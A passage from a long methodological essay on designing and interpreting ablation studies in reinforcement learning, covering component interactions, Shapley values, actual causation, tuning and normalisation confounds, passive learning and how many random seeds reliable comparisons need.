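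Testing the extra recipes can still take fewer runs overall. By the usual formula for 80% power at the 5% significance level, detecting the 5-point drop from one removal in the backup case takes about 900 seeds for each of two recipes. Those 1,800 runs would establish only that one of the penalties has a small effect when the other is present. Detecting the interaction of −65, and so the backup, takes about ten seeds for each of four recipes, or 40 runs, though the formula is rough for so few runs.

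Interactions also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the rate is 50% with neither factor, 80% with either one alone and 94% with both. The interaction is then −16 points. But the odds are about 1, 4, 4 and 16, so each factor multiplies the odds by about four whether or not the other is present. An interaction this modest may arise only because a rate cannot exceed 100%. The interactions in the two worked cases have the same sign on both scales.

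Researchers can reduce the number of combinations they train. *CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, trains all eight combinations of three components with the same budget for each, then adds a fourth component only to the best and most informative versions. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, mentions fractional designs, which run a chosen subset of the combinations and can still estimate main effects and some interactions.

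Running fewer combinations means assuming that other interactions are absent. Suppose that only four of the eight combinations of A, B and C are run: each factor alone, and all three together. If A does nothing but B and C jointly produce the behaviour, it might occur in 10% of trials with each factor alone and 90% with all three. The design estimates A's main effect as the average of the two runs with A minus the average of the two without it. That gives 50 − 10 = 40 points, even though A has no effect.

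### Removing from the full system and adding to a bare one

Krishnamachari describes two common designs for ablations, leave-one-out and add-one-in, which starts from a baseline and adds components one at a time. Adding either penalty to the bare reward raises the rate by 70 points in the backup case and has no effect in the joint case. Removing either penalty from the full reward lowers the rate by 5 points in the backup case and 80 in the joint case. Each design therefore finds an effect that the other misses. With two factors, the removal effect minus the addition effect equals the interaction, which is 5 − 70 = −65 points in the backup case and 80 − 0 = 80 points in the joint case.

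If the experimenter keeps each addition before making the next, the gains do sum to the total, but the gain credited to each addition depends on the order. In the backup case, the penalty added first is credited with 70 points and the other with 5. A bare system may also perform too badly to show the behaviour. For example, a robot has to be able to stand before it can shuffle.

When an agent has five or more components, adding them one at a time and removing them one at a time still leaves most combinations untested. Obando-Ceron and Castro added each component to DQN and removed each from Rainbow, which shows how a component behaves with none of the other five and with all of them, but not with two or three.

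### Averaging over orders: the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players, removes the dependence on order by averaging over all orders. Let N be the set of n parts and v(C) the outcome when only the parts in C are present. The share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ_{C ⊆ N∖{i}} [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

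The second bracket is what i adds to the parts already there, and the first is the fraction of orders in which exactly those parts come before i. For two parts, the share is the average of the adding and removing effects:

backup case: φ_A = ½(70 + 5) = 37.5

joint case: φ_A = ½(0 + 80) = 40

B gets the same share in each case, so the two shares sum to the full effect of each pair, 75 and 80. With two parts, the Shapley value equals the main effect. With three, it gives more weight than the main effect does to the settings where the other parts are all absent or all present. Its shares still sum to the total effect, while main effects generally don't.

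*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) gives the standard argument for preferring Shapley values to leave-one-out. If two representations in a network play the same critical role and only one is necessary, leave-one-out gives each a value of zero, while their Shapley values are equal and positive. *ModelLens* (2026), which describes a system for choosing among trained models, reports such a pair in a model's name and its written description. Each helps considerably alone but adds little to the other, a redundancy that leave-one-out obscured. *HyperSHAP* (2025) applies the same idea to training settings. Earlier analyses changed settings one after another from a reference configuration to the one under study, whereas *HyperSHAP* considers every subset of those changes.

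Averaging each factor's effect into a single share hides how the factors combine. Suppose the behaviour's rate is measured with neither factor, with A alone, with B alone and with both. Rates of 10, 90, 90 and 90 give each factor a share of 40, and so do 10, 10, 10 and 90, and 10, 50, 50 and 90. The factors replace each other in the first system, need each other in the second, and act independently in the third. A designer who wants to stop the behaviour must remove both factors in the first system but only one in the second, and she can't tell from the shares which system she has. A factor's share can also be zero because opposite effects cancel, as when A raises the rate by 30 points without B and lowers it by 30 with B. The shares should be reported with the interaction or, better, the whole table of rates.

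### Shapley values for an agent's observations

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) treats the features of an agent's observation as the players. The outcome v(C) can be the probability of an action, or the return, when the agent observes only the features in C. A feature's share can differ greatly between the two. In one of the paper's examples, an agent turns left at a junction if it sees a road sign and right otherwise, and both routes are equally short. The sign gets a large share when the outcome is the probability of the action, but none when it is the return.

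In one version of a taxi task, the agent must collect a passenger and then drive to a destination. Before the pickup, observing the destination gets a negative share of the performance, because an agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is becomes more likely to drive to the wrong place. If the agent also knows where the passenger is, the destination presumably makes no difference before the pickup. The negative share then describes an agent that is missing some observations, and does not mean that the actual agent, which sees everything, would drive better without the destination.

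*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) includes its own backup case. A vehicle turns right at a junction where a sign shows both a direction and a distance. Its probability of turning right is 1 if it sees either cue or both, and 0.5 if it sees neither, so each cue gets a Shapley value of 0.25. A vehicle that chose at random unless it saw both cues would give them the same values. Another vehicle in the paper uses only the direction, which gets the whole 0.5. The two vehicles in the paper act identically when they see the full sign, so the difference in Shapley values comes from what they do, or what the analyst assumes they would do, when part of it is missing.

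A trained policy does not define how the agent behaves when some features are unknown, so Beechey and colleagues mainly average the policy's action probabilities over the situations the agent visits that match the known features. This can make a feature look like a backup when the agent ignores it. The two-maze agent, for example, chooses its arm by the floor. In the paired mazes the pill's location reveals the floor, so if we treat the agent's choices as certain, the average gives the correct arm a probability of 1 when only the floor is known and also when only the pill's location is known. Floor and pill therefore get 0.25 each, although the agent ignores the pill. Drawing the missing feature independently of the known one gives 0.5 to the floor and nothing to the pill, but it requires running the policy on combinations that never occurred in training. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge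 that their usual method can give a share to a feature that a model never uses.

Calculating Shapley values exactly is rarely practical, and later papers such as *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cover how to estimate them. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, extend the approach to Atari games by compressing the images into 16 learned features. One of their agents for Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout the recorded episodes, and its features got negligible shares. This result is correct for the situations the agent visited, but it doesn't show whether other inputs would have changed its action.

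*MACIE* (2025) divides a team's result among its agents. In a grid world with two agents, separate counterfactuals gave them 4.20 and 5.80, a total of 10.00, while their Shapley values were 4.867 and 5.333, which sum to the full effect of 10.20. If each counterfactual removes one agent, exact Shapley values must preserve the 1.60 gap between the two agents, which would give 4.30 and 5.90. The gap between the reported Shapley values is only 0.47, so either the counterfactuals do something other than remove an agent or the Shapley values are poor estimates.

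### Two matches and one fire

In the extreme backup case, which philosophers call overdetermination, two sufficient causes are both present, so neither is necessary. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, imagine two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest, when either match would burn it down. By the "but-for" test used in law, neither match caused the fire, because the other would have started it anyway. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) states the usual view that passing this test is sufficient but not necessary for being an actual cause.

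Halpern and Pearl therefore allow the test under altered circumstances. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if both occurred, if X = x contains nothing superfluous, and if some setting w′ of other variables W makes the outcome depend on X:

[X ← x′, W ← w′] ¬φ

The arrows denote interventions, and ¬φ means that the outcome does not occur. A further condition ensures that changing W alone does not prevent the outcome. With X left at x, the outcome must still occur when any of the variables in W take their new values, even if others on the causal path are held at their original ones. To test one match, let W be the other match and set it to unlit. The fire now depends on the match being tested, so each match is a cause. Each is also a cause in a damp forest where the fire needs both, so classifying each match as a cause does not distinguish the two cases, and neither does its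 Shapley share.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. Under this definition, the pair of matches is the cause in the dry forest and each match is only part of it, whereas in the damp forest each match is a cause by itself. Halpern acknowledges that he knows no way to prove a definition of causation right. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) adopts his version and lists several rivals.

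His version also handles a backup that never came into play. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Without her throw, Billy's would have broken the bottle. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact, so her throw counts as a cause and Billy's does not.

An agent can have the same structure. Suppose that a vehicle brakes when its camera detects an obstacle and consults a range sensor only when the camera detects nothing. Let C and S record whether the camera and the sensor detect the obstacle, and H whether the sensor's signal reaches the brake:

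H = S and not C

Brake = C or H

When both devices detect an obstacle, blanking the camera leaves the braking unchanged, because H switches on. If H is held at its actual value of 0, blanking the camera stops the braking, so the camera caused it. No such test identifies the sensor as a cause. An experimenter who can find H in the network can run this test by holding its activation fixed. The same technique measures a part's direct contribution when other parts compensate.

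### "Removing it changed nothing, so it played no part"

If an agent behaves the same after a part is removed, this shows only that the part was unnecessary given everything else in the system. The part may have been one of two sufficient causes, or it may have been the active cause, with a backup that took over only after it was removed.

Individual agents can also change while the overall rate stays the same. Halpern and Pearl's definition concerns single events, while an ablation across seeds compares frequencies. In the backup case, removing A lowers the rate from 85% to 80%. From these two rates, we can tell only that between 5% and 20% of all seeds lost the shuffle and up to 15% gained it.

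An ablation study supports the claim that a part plays no role in producing a behaviour only if the part's effect is close to zero in every relevant combination of parts, not just in the full system. Testing these combinations is often feasible for a trained agent, since each combination of blanked inputs requires only more episodes, but usually not for training ablations, where each combination requires a new training run. Ten parts give 1,024 combinations, but the full system plus every single and double removal gives only 56. Designers can cut the number further by testing double removals only for parts that could plausibly do the same job, such as two penalties on the same movement or two sensors that detect the same obstacle. Even all 56 combinations would fail to reveal the causes of a behaviour that any one of three parts is sufficient to produce, because at least one of the three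 would remain after every double removal.

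## What else changes when one component is removed?

Even testing every combination of components can mislead if removing one also introduces a confound. Most confounds come from how the experimenter sets up the comparison, but one is specific to reinforcement learning, where an agent that behaves differently also collects different training data.

### Settings tuned for the full agent

Hyperparameters are settings that designers choose before training, such as the learning rate. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) counts 16 in DQN and 25 in Rainbow. Designers often tune hyperparameters for the full agent and reuse the same values for the ablated one.

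Suppose that the full agent scores 90 at its best settings, h*. Without part i, the agent scores 50 at those settings and 80 at a lower learning rate. The effect of the part is then

settings kept: B(c, h*) − B(c∖i, h*) = 90 − 50 = 40

settings retuned: max_h B(c, h) − max_h B(c∖i, h) = 90 − 80 = 10

When B is the score that guided the tuning, retuning can only raise the ablated agent's score, apart from chance. Reusing the original settings therefore makes the part look more important than retuning would. For other measures, such as how often a robot shuffles, reusing the settings can either overstate or understate the part's importance.

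Researchers usually control for differences in tuning by giving every arm the same tuning budget. For example, *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which compares agents that attack simulated computer networks, gave each algorithm 250 tuning trials and then trained new agents with the best settings on five control seeds. In an ablation, however, the full agent may have extra settings for the component being tested, so the same number of trials would search its options less thoroughly.

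The search also has to include the hyperparameters that most affect performance. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that sensitivity is usually concentrated in one hyperparameter, but not always the same one. On 54 Atari games, every algorithm was most sensitive to the learning rate. On several continuous-control tasks, one algorithm was most sensitive to its action horizon, the number of actions it commits to at once. Retuning only the learning rate in those cases would leave an ablated agent at a disadvantage.

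Adkins and colleagues measured how much an algorithm depends on separate tuning for each task. If Γ(e, h) is the score in environment e with settings h, on a common scale, the sensitivity is

Φ = mean_e max_h Γ(e, h) − max_h mean_e Γ(e, h)

Φ is an algorithm's score when its settings are tuned separately for each environment, minus its score under the best single setting for all of them. Adkins and colleagues trained PPO and six versions of it that add some form of normalisation on five simulated robot tasks, using 625 settings and 200 runs of each. All three ways of normalising the advantages raised the separately tuned score, but they also raised Φ, and for two of them Φ rose by more than the score did. Removing either of those two would therefore lower performance under separate tuning but raise it under a single shared setting.

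Retuning the agent after removing a part makes two changes instead of one, so it answers a different question from keeping the original settings. Keeping the settings shows what the part does in the recipe that produced the full agent, which may include protecting it from a learning rate that would otherwise be too high. Retuning shows whether a well-adjusted agent needs the part. It also helps to train the full agent at the ablated agent's best settings. If the full agent scores 85 there, the part adds 40 points at the high learning rate and 5 at the low one, so it mainly helps by letting the agent tolerate a high learning rate.

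### Reward scale and normalisation

When an experimenter removes a reward term, automatic normalisation can rescale the terms that remain. The standard PPO code divides each reward by the standard deviation (sd) of a running discounted sum:

S_t = γS_{t−1} + r_t,  scaled reward = r_t / sd(S)

Suppose that with a large penalty, the standard deviation used to scale rewards is 10, so a task reward of 1 becomes 0.1. If removing the penalty lowers the standard deviation to 2, the same task reward becomes 0.5. Removing the penalty has then also made the task reward five times as large relative to the unchanged entropy bonus, and the new agent may explore less for that reason alone.

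One control is to keep dividing by the full agent's standard deviation. Another is to keep the penalty and multiply the whole scaled reward by five. If normalisation is itself the part under test, the learning rate should vary along with it, as in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), which combined several normalisation choices with four learning rates.

Rounding can also make the scale of weight updates matter. Earlier work had argued that reinforcement learning changes only a few of a language model's weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) traced this pattern in their own models to bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which very small weight changes round to zero. With a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer limited to a few weights.

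### Network size, computing and training time

Removing a module also removes its weights. If a memory layer holds a third of the network's weights, an agent without it might do worse only because its network is smaller. To test this, the experimenter can replace the memory layer with a layer of the same size that receives only the current observation.

Computation is harder to match between the full and ablated agents, because environment steps, network updates and processor time can rarely all be equal at once. CURL's contrastive loss, for example, came with extra encoder updates. Equal steps and updates are better for testing what causes a behaviour, and equal processor time is better for judging whether the component is worth the computation it uses.

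Agents trained for the same number of steps can still be at different stages of learning. *SoK* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, compared PPO's default settings with three versions that each changed one hyperparameter, using twenty agents per version. Final performance differed drastically, but two of the four versions were still improving when the comparison ended at 2.5 million steps. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites evidence that rankings of algorithms can change with the length of training and from one environment to another. Whole learning curves help to show whether a component changes an agent's final behaviour or only how soon the agent reaches it.

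### Episodes that end early

Many episodes end when the agent fails, for example when a robot falls. Suppose the full robot stumbles twice per 100 steps and lasts 1,000 steps, while the ablated robot stumbles five times per 100 steps and lasts 200. The full robot then stumbles 20 times per episode and the ablated robot 10 times, so counting stumbles per episode makes the clumsier robot look better.

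A rate per step corrects for the difference in episode length, but it still compares one robot's mostly steady walking with the other's first moments after a start. It is fairer to compare both robots over their first 200 steps or to start them from the same recorded positions. Early endings also affect training. With episodes of 1,000 and 200 steps, a budget of 10,000 episodes would give one robot 10 million steps of experience and the other 2 million, so the budget should be set in steps.

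Switching off the rule that ends an episode after a fall is a useful check at test time. During training, it also changes which behaviour earns reward, since a robot could then collect a survival bonus while lying on the ground.

### Clipping or code?

A new method often differs from an old one in many ways at once. Krishnamachari warns that most of the gain may come from a well-tuned baseline bundled with the new component. The best-known case in reinforcement learning is PPO's advantage over TRPO.

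TRPO and PPO both try to keep each new policy close to the previous one, because data from the old policy are unreliable for evaluating a very different one. TRPO limits the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. PPO uses the clipped objective that GRPO later adopted. PPO scored higher, and researchers widely credited the clipping.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine other changes in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper barely described or left out. These "code-level optimisations", which the TRPO baselines lacked, include scaling and clipping rewards, normalising observations and starting the network from special weights.

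They first trained PPO on two simulated walking tasks with all 16 combinations of four of the optimisations: reward scaling, the special starting weights, a falling learning rate and clipping the value estimates. For each combination, they tried a grid of learning rates with five seeds and kept the best rate. The first three optimisations each had a significant effect, and PPO needed them to reach its highest scores within the grid.

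They then crossed the update rule with the optimisations, training at least 80 agents for each estimate:

| Update rule | Code-level optimisations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

The usual comparison sets the last row against the top one and gives PPO a lead of 501, 470 and 220 points. The Shapley values of the two factors divide that lead as follows:

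| Share of PPO's lead | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule | 93 | 73 | −68 |
| Code-level optimisations | 408 | 397 | 288 |

The optimisations account for more than four fifths of the lead on the first two tasks and more than all of it on the third. The factors also interact. On Humanoid, PPO's update rule scored 88 points higher than TRPO's without the optimisations and 224 points lower with them. Engstrom and colleagues summarise the update rule by its largest effect in either direction, which is 224 on Humanoid, so their summary figure doesn't show that this effect favoured TRPO.

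The researchers also removed the clipping from PPO. Without it, agents scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, and the researchers conclude that PPO without clipping often matches standard PPO. It matched standard PPO on Humanoid but scored 425 points less on Walker2d, where the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The researchers searched for the best combination of optimisations for the version without clipping, but kept the usual combination for standard PPO. The chosen versions also differed in learning rates and entropy bonus. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can do well without clipping, but it doesn't isolate what clipping does in standard PPO. TRPO with the optimisations had the same wider search, which may have contributed to its lead on Humanoid.

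The optimisations also changed how training proceeded. On Humanoid, the KL divergence between successive PPO policies tended to rise throughout training without the optimisations. With them, it peaked about halfway and then fell, although the clipped objective was the same. Neither version kept its probability ratios within the clipping limit. Clipping has no effect on the first update from each batch, so that update can push a ratio past the limit, where the clipped term provides no gradient to bring it back. How far the policy moves therefore depends heavily on how the optimiser takes its steps.

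Engstrom and colleagues explained the scores and the course of training, but they did not measure whether the optimisations changed how the simulated bodies walked.

### An agent makes its own data

Because a reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, removing a component can also change what the agent learns from later:

component → update → policy → behaviour → new data → later policy

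When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, their four-legged robots tapped the ground, possibly in part because the removal changed the robots' early experience. A robot that happens to tap early in training collects a lot of experience of tapping and little of longer strides, so it may later refine the tapping instead of learning to trot. The ablation doesn't test this explanation.

The change in data is a confound if the claim is that a component helps a network learn more from the same experience. If the claim is that robots trained with the energy term learn to walk differently, an experimenter should let the data change, because that change is part of how the term works.

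To separate the two claims, let A(c) be an agent that trains with recipe c on its own data, and P(c, D) a passive learner that trains with the same recipe on recorded data D. Averaged over seeds,

total effect = B(A(c)) − B(A(c∖i))

fixed-data effect = B(P(c, D)) − B(P(c∖i, D))

The total effect covers the whole chain. The fixed-data effect cuts the link from behaviour to new data.

### Learning from another agent's play

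In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) built such a comparison and found a serious problem with it. They modelled the comparison on a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

In the tandem version, two deep Q-learning agents have the same architecture but different starting weights. The active agent plays an Atari game, and both agents train on identical batches of its experience in the same order. The passive agent plays only during evaluation. Across 57 games, the passive agents generally did much worse, although the same data had been enough for the active agents. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in an average of more than 75% of the situations in the data.

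Ostrovski and colleagues attribute most of the gap to actions that the active agent rarely takes. The passive network has little data on these actions, so it has to extrapolate their values. If it overestimates an action's value, the passive agent chooses that action when it plays but never trains on the worse-than-expected result.

Several further experiments support this account:

- Giving the passive agent the active agent's own learning targets closed only a little of the gap.
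- More random exploration by the active agent, which puts more of the rare actions into the data, helped the passive one.
- When the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from that agent's continuing play, its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.
- When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished.

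An experimenter who compares an active full agent with a passive ablated one therefore measures two things at once:

B(A(c)) − B(P(c∖i, D)) = [B(A(c)) − B(P(c, D))] + [B(P(c, D)) − B(P(c∖i, D))]

Comparing an active full agent with a passive ablated agent combines the drop in score from learning passively with the fixed-data effect of removing the component. Suppose the active full agent scores 100, the passive full agent 40 and the passive ablated agent 35. Of the 65-point difference between the first and last agents, 60 points come from passive learning and 5 from removing the component. To isolate the fixed-data effect, both agents in the comparison have to be passive.

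Removing a component may have a different effect when agents learn passively from fixed data than in ordinary training, where each agent collects its own. If removal lowers the score from 100 to 70 in ordinary training but by only 5 points on fixed data, the other 25 points are not necessarily due to the full agent collecting better data. The component may help only when the agent can correct its mistakes, or the passive agents may perform too poorly for the component to make much difference. The choice of data also matters, so it is worth training both passive agents on data from an ablated agent as well as on data from a full one.

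Ostrovski and colleagues trained a distributional algorithm passively on data from an ordinary deep Q-learning agent. It did significantly better than the ordinary passive learner in some games and worse in others. Distributional learning therefore affects what an agent learns from a fixed set of data, apart from any effect on the data it later collects. They also found, on simple control tasks, that wider networks reduced the gap between active and passive agents, while deeper ones tended to increase it. If an ablation removes weights from a network, replacing them with extra width could therefore affect learning from fixed data differently than replacing them with extra depth.

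*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended the design to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. On 31 tasks, with equal numbers of training steps and three seeds, passive learners usually did worse than active ones. The researchers then gave a passive learner an exact copy of the active agent's model at every training step. The gap nearly disappeared on a hopping task but stayed large on a four-legged one, so the difficulty is sometimes mainly in the model and sometimes also in the policy.

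Letting the passive agent collect about 10% of its own data largely restored its performance. An ablation could therefore have both arms share 90% of their data and each collect the rest itself. This no longer holds the data strictly fixed, but it is closer to ordinary training.

### When the data source is the part under test

For language models, researchers have ablated the data source itself. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, and it tends to damage the model's other abilities more than reinforcement learning does. The two methods differ in whose answers the model trains on, and also in whether training makes wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues crossed these factors on a set of science questions:

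| Source of answers | Training penalises wrong answers | Training uses only right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, during training | GRPO | A simple policy-gradient method |
| Outside the model | SimPO | Supervised fine-tuning |

Both methods in the top row preserved old abilities better than either method in the bottom row. Penalising wrong answers made little difference. Shenfeld and colleagues trained models under many settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain these results.

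In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by removing parts of GRPO. Dropping the penalty on moving away from the original model had little effect on forgetting, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. They also compared GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't use advantages. Models trained with REINFORCE often learned less, which could explain why they forgot little. On an arithmetic task, however, a Qwen model gained 11.9 points with REINFORCE and 10.4 with supervised fine-tuning. Its average accuracy on other tasks rose by 0.1 points with REINFORCE and fell by 29.2 with fine-tuning, so learning less cannot explain why it forgot less with REINFORCE in this case.

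Passive learning worked much better for Shenfeld and colleagues than it did in the Atari games. They found that supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning and forgetting. Ostrovski and colleagues closed most of the gap between the passive and active networks by training the passive network to copy the active network's outputs directly. A learner that copies good outputs doesn't have to work out the value of actions missing from the data. Before using fixed data in an ablation, an experimenter can therefore check that the full recipe still produces the behaviour in question when the agent is trained passively.

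## How do chance and choices made after the results mislead?

An ablation with no confound can still mislead, because agents trained with the same recipe differ from one random seed to another. If five full agents happen to learn well and five ablated ones happen to learn badly, the ablated part looks like the cause. The risk grows when a researcher decides what to ablate, measure or report after seeing some of the results.

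### One algorithm that looked like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained ten agents to make a simulated cheetah run, using TRPO with the same settings and changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked like those of two different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread within the groups, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, averaged over all of training. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups do not really differ.

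This shows that such a split exists, but not how often a researcher would get one. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and Henderson and colleagues describe their groups only as "two sets of 5". If ten runs were drawn from a normal distribution and sorted into the better five and the worse five, comparing the two groups would typically give a t of about 4 and a p-value of about 0.003.

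Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often chance alone produces a significant difference. They first compared the control algorithm DDPG with itself, using five seeds per group, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They then repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, gave a significant difference slightly more than 5% of the time. A test based on resampling the runs gave one about 10% of the time. Even in an honest comparison, then, a difference due to chance will look like a causal effect about once in every ten to twenty tries.

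### How many seeds an effect needs

Suppose that a behavioural measure varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points in both arms. By Verma's formula, detecting a 5-point effect with 80% power at the 5% level takes this many seeds per arm:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · 10² / 5² ≈ 63

The smallest effect that can be reliably detected with n seeds per arm is Δ ≈ 2.8 · 10 · √(2/n), which is about 18 points for five seeds.

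| Seeds per arm | Effect detected with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 5-point effect | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.9 | 9% | 16.0 |
| 5 | 17.7 | 12% | 12.4 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 20% | 8.8 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 35% | 6.2 |
| 63 | 5.0 | 80% | 3.5 |

The normal approximation behind these figures is optimistic for small groups because it treats the standard deviation as known. A t-test with five seeds per arm needs an effect of about 20 points. Estimating the standard deviation from a small pilot is also risky. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a five-run pilot underestimates it by 40%, which would lead a researcher to choose 7 seeds when the experiment needed 17.

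Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With five seeds per arm, a real 5-point effect is significant only if chance inflates the measured effect to at least 12.4 points.

Averages are especially unreliable when each run either succeeds or fails. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a paper on evolving learning algorithms with language models, gives an example from MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley. A run's return is about −130 if it solves the task and −200 if it doesn't. Three seeds of one evolved program included two failures and averaged −178.6. Over ten seeds, eight runs succeeded and the average was −144.9. If 80% of runs succeed, about one in ten sets of three seeds will contain at least two failures. When agents either learn a behaviour or don't, the share of seeds that learn it is more informative than the average.

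Some of the variation between runs comes from the evaluation and not from training. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained agents to find a ball in small grid worlds and then evaluated each finished agent several times on the same maps. The variance of one run's result is

V = σ²_seed + σ²_seed×map / n_m + σ²_noise / (n_m · n_r)

Here n_m is the number of maps and n_r is the number of evaluations on each map. The middle term accounts for maps that suit some seeds better than others. For the final success rate, about ten pairs of agents were enough to detect a 10-point gap. When the measure was whether or not an agent had learned the task, 76% of the variance was evaluation noise, and detecting the same gap would take about a hundred pairs. Averaging four evaluations of each agent would cut the total variance by 57% without training more agents.

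### A null result from five seeds

Colas and colleagues also compared two versions of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and the other to its network's weights. With five seeds each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test gave p = 0.1. Researchers who stopped there might have reported no significant difference and concluded that the type of noise didn't matter. With ten seeds each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and p was 0.0037.

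A non-significant result can be consistent with a large effect. If five seeds per arm with a standard deviation of 10 give a gap of 3 points, the 95% interval runs from about −9 to 15, so the part could be harmful, useless or very useful. To conclude that a part makes no important difference, a researcher needs an interval that lies entirely within a margin chosen beforehand. Zhang's comparison of leaky and hardened tests did this in one direction, for harm.

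In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran each of five published algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The medians in the original papers, mostly from five to twenty runs, were often far above or below the expected value. For one pair of algorithms, the published ranking may be reversed. Estimating the median precisely took 50 to 100 runs. The paper therefore recommends reporting intervals instead of single numbers.

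Agarwal and colleagues compute confidence intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly draws runs with replacement from each game's own runs, recalculates the overall score, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. They also prefer the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because it needs fewer runs than the median. Colas and colleagues advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Agarwal and colleagues can use fewer per game because they combine many games, but an ablation that tries to explain one behaviour usually involves a single task, so the 20-run minimum applies to it.

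### What researchers do now

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues described 3 to 10 runs as usual. Krishnamachari gives 10 seeds as a practical minimum and calls 30 comfortable. Practice still varies. *RL-IF* (2026), on tracing how training data influence an agent, used at least three seeds and reported standard errors. *ToolSearcher* (2026), on training models to select tools, omits error bars because of the cost and states that fixing the seed "ensures the reliability of our experiments". Fixing the seed helps others repeat the same run, but it provides no evidence that another seed would give a similar result.

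A confidence interval from three seeds can be narrow by luck. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, used ten seeds in its main results after testing its tasks with 20. On average, the confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 differed from them.

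### Twenty ablations of parts that do nothing

Suppose that a team ablates 20 parts, none of which has any effect, and tests each at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a team runs 20 ablations and publishes only the one that "worked", readers will see a significant result and have no way of knowing about the other 19. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0025. This keeps the risk of any false positive across the 20 tests at or below 5%, but detecting a 5-point effect then takes about 120 seeds per arm instead of 63.

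Ablations in one study are not quite independent, because each comparison uses the same full agents. This makes a study somewhat less likely to contain any false findings, but a study that contains one is more likely to contain others. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 10 points, the full agents' average will be at least 4.5 points too high in about one study in six, and that error will inflate the apparent usefulness of every part by the same amount. Training more full agents reduces this error. In a study with 20 ablated versions and five seeds for each, training 22 full agents instead of five takes only 17 more runs and cuts the variance of every comparison by 39%.

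The full agents' average is especially likely to be too high if the designers kept this recipe because it scored best. *RLDISCOVER* re-evaluated programs it had selected as the best of many candidates, and on seven of nine tasks they did worse than when they were selected. *Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of how much Atari agents vary, warns that researchers who select among seeds can run into the same problem without knowing it. If designers reuse the winning runs as the baseline for an ablation, some of the recipe's good luck will look like the effect of its components.

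### Choosing the part, the measure and the runs

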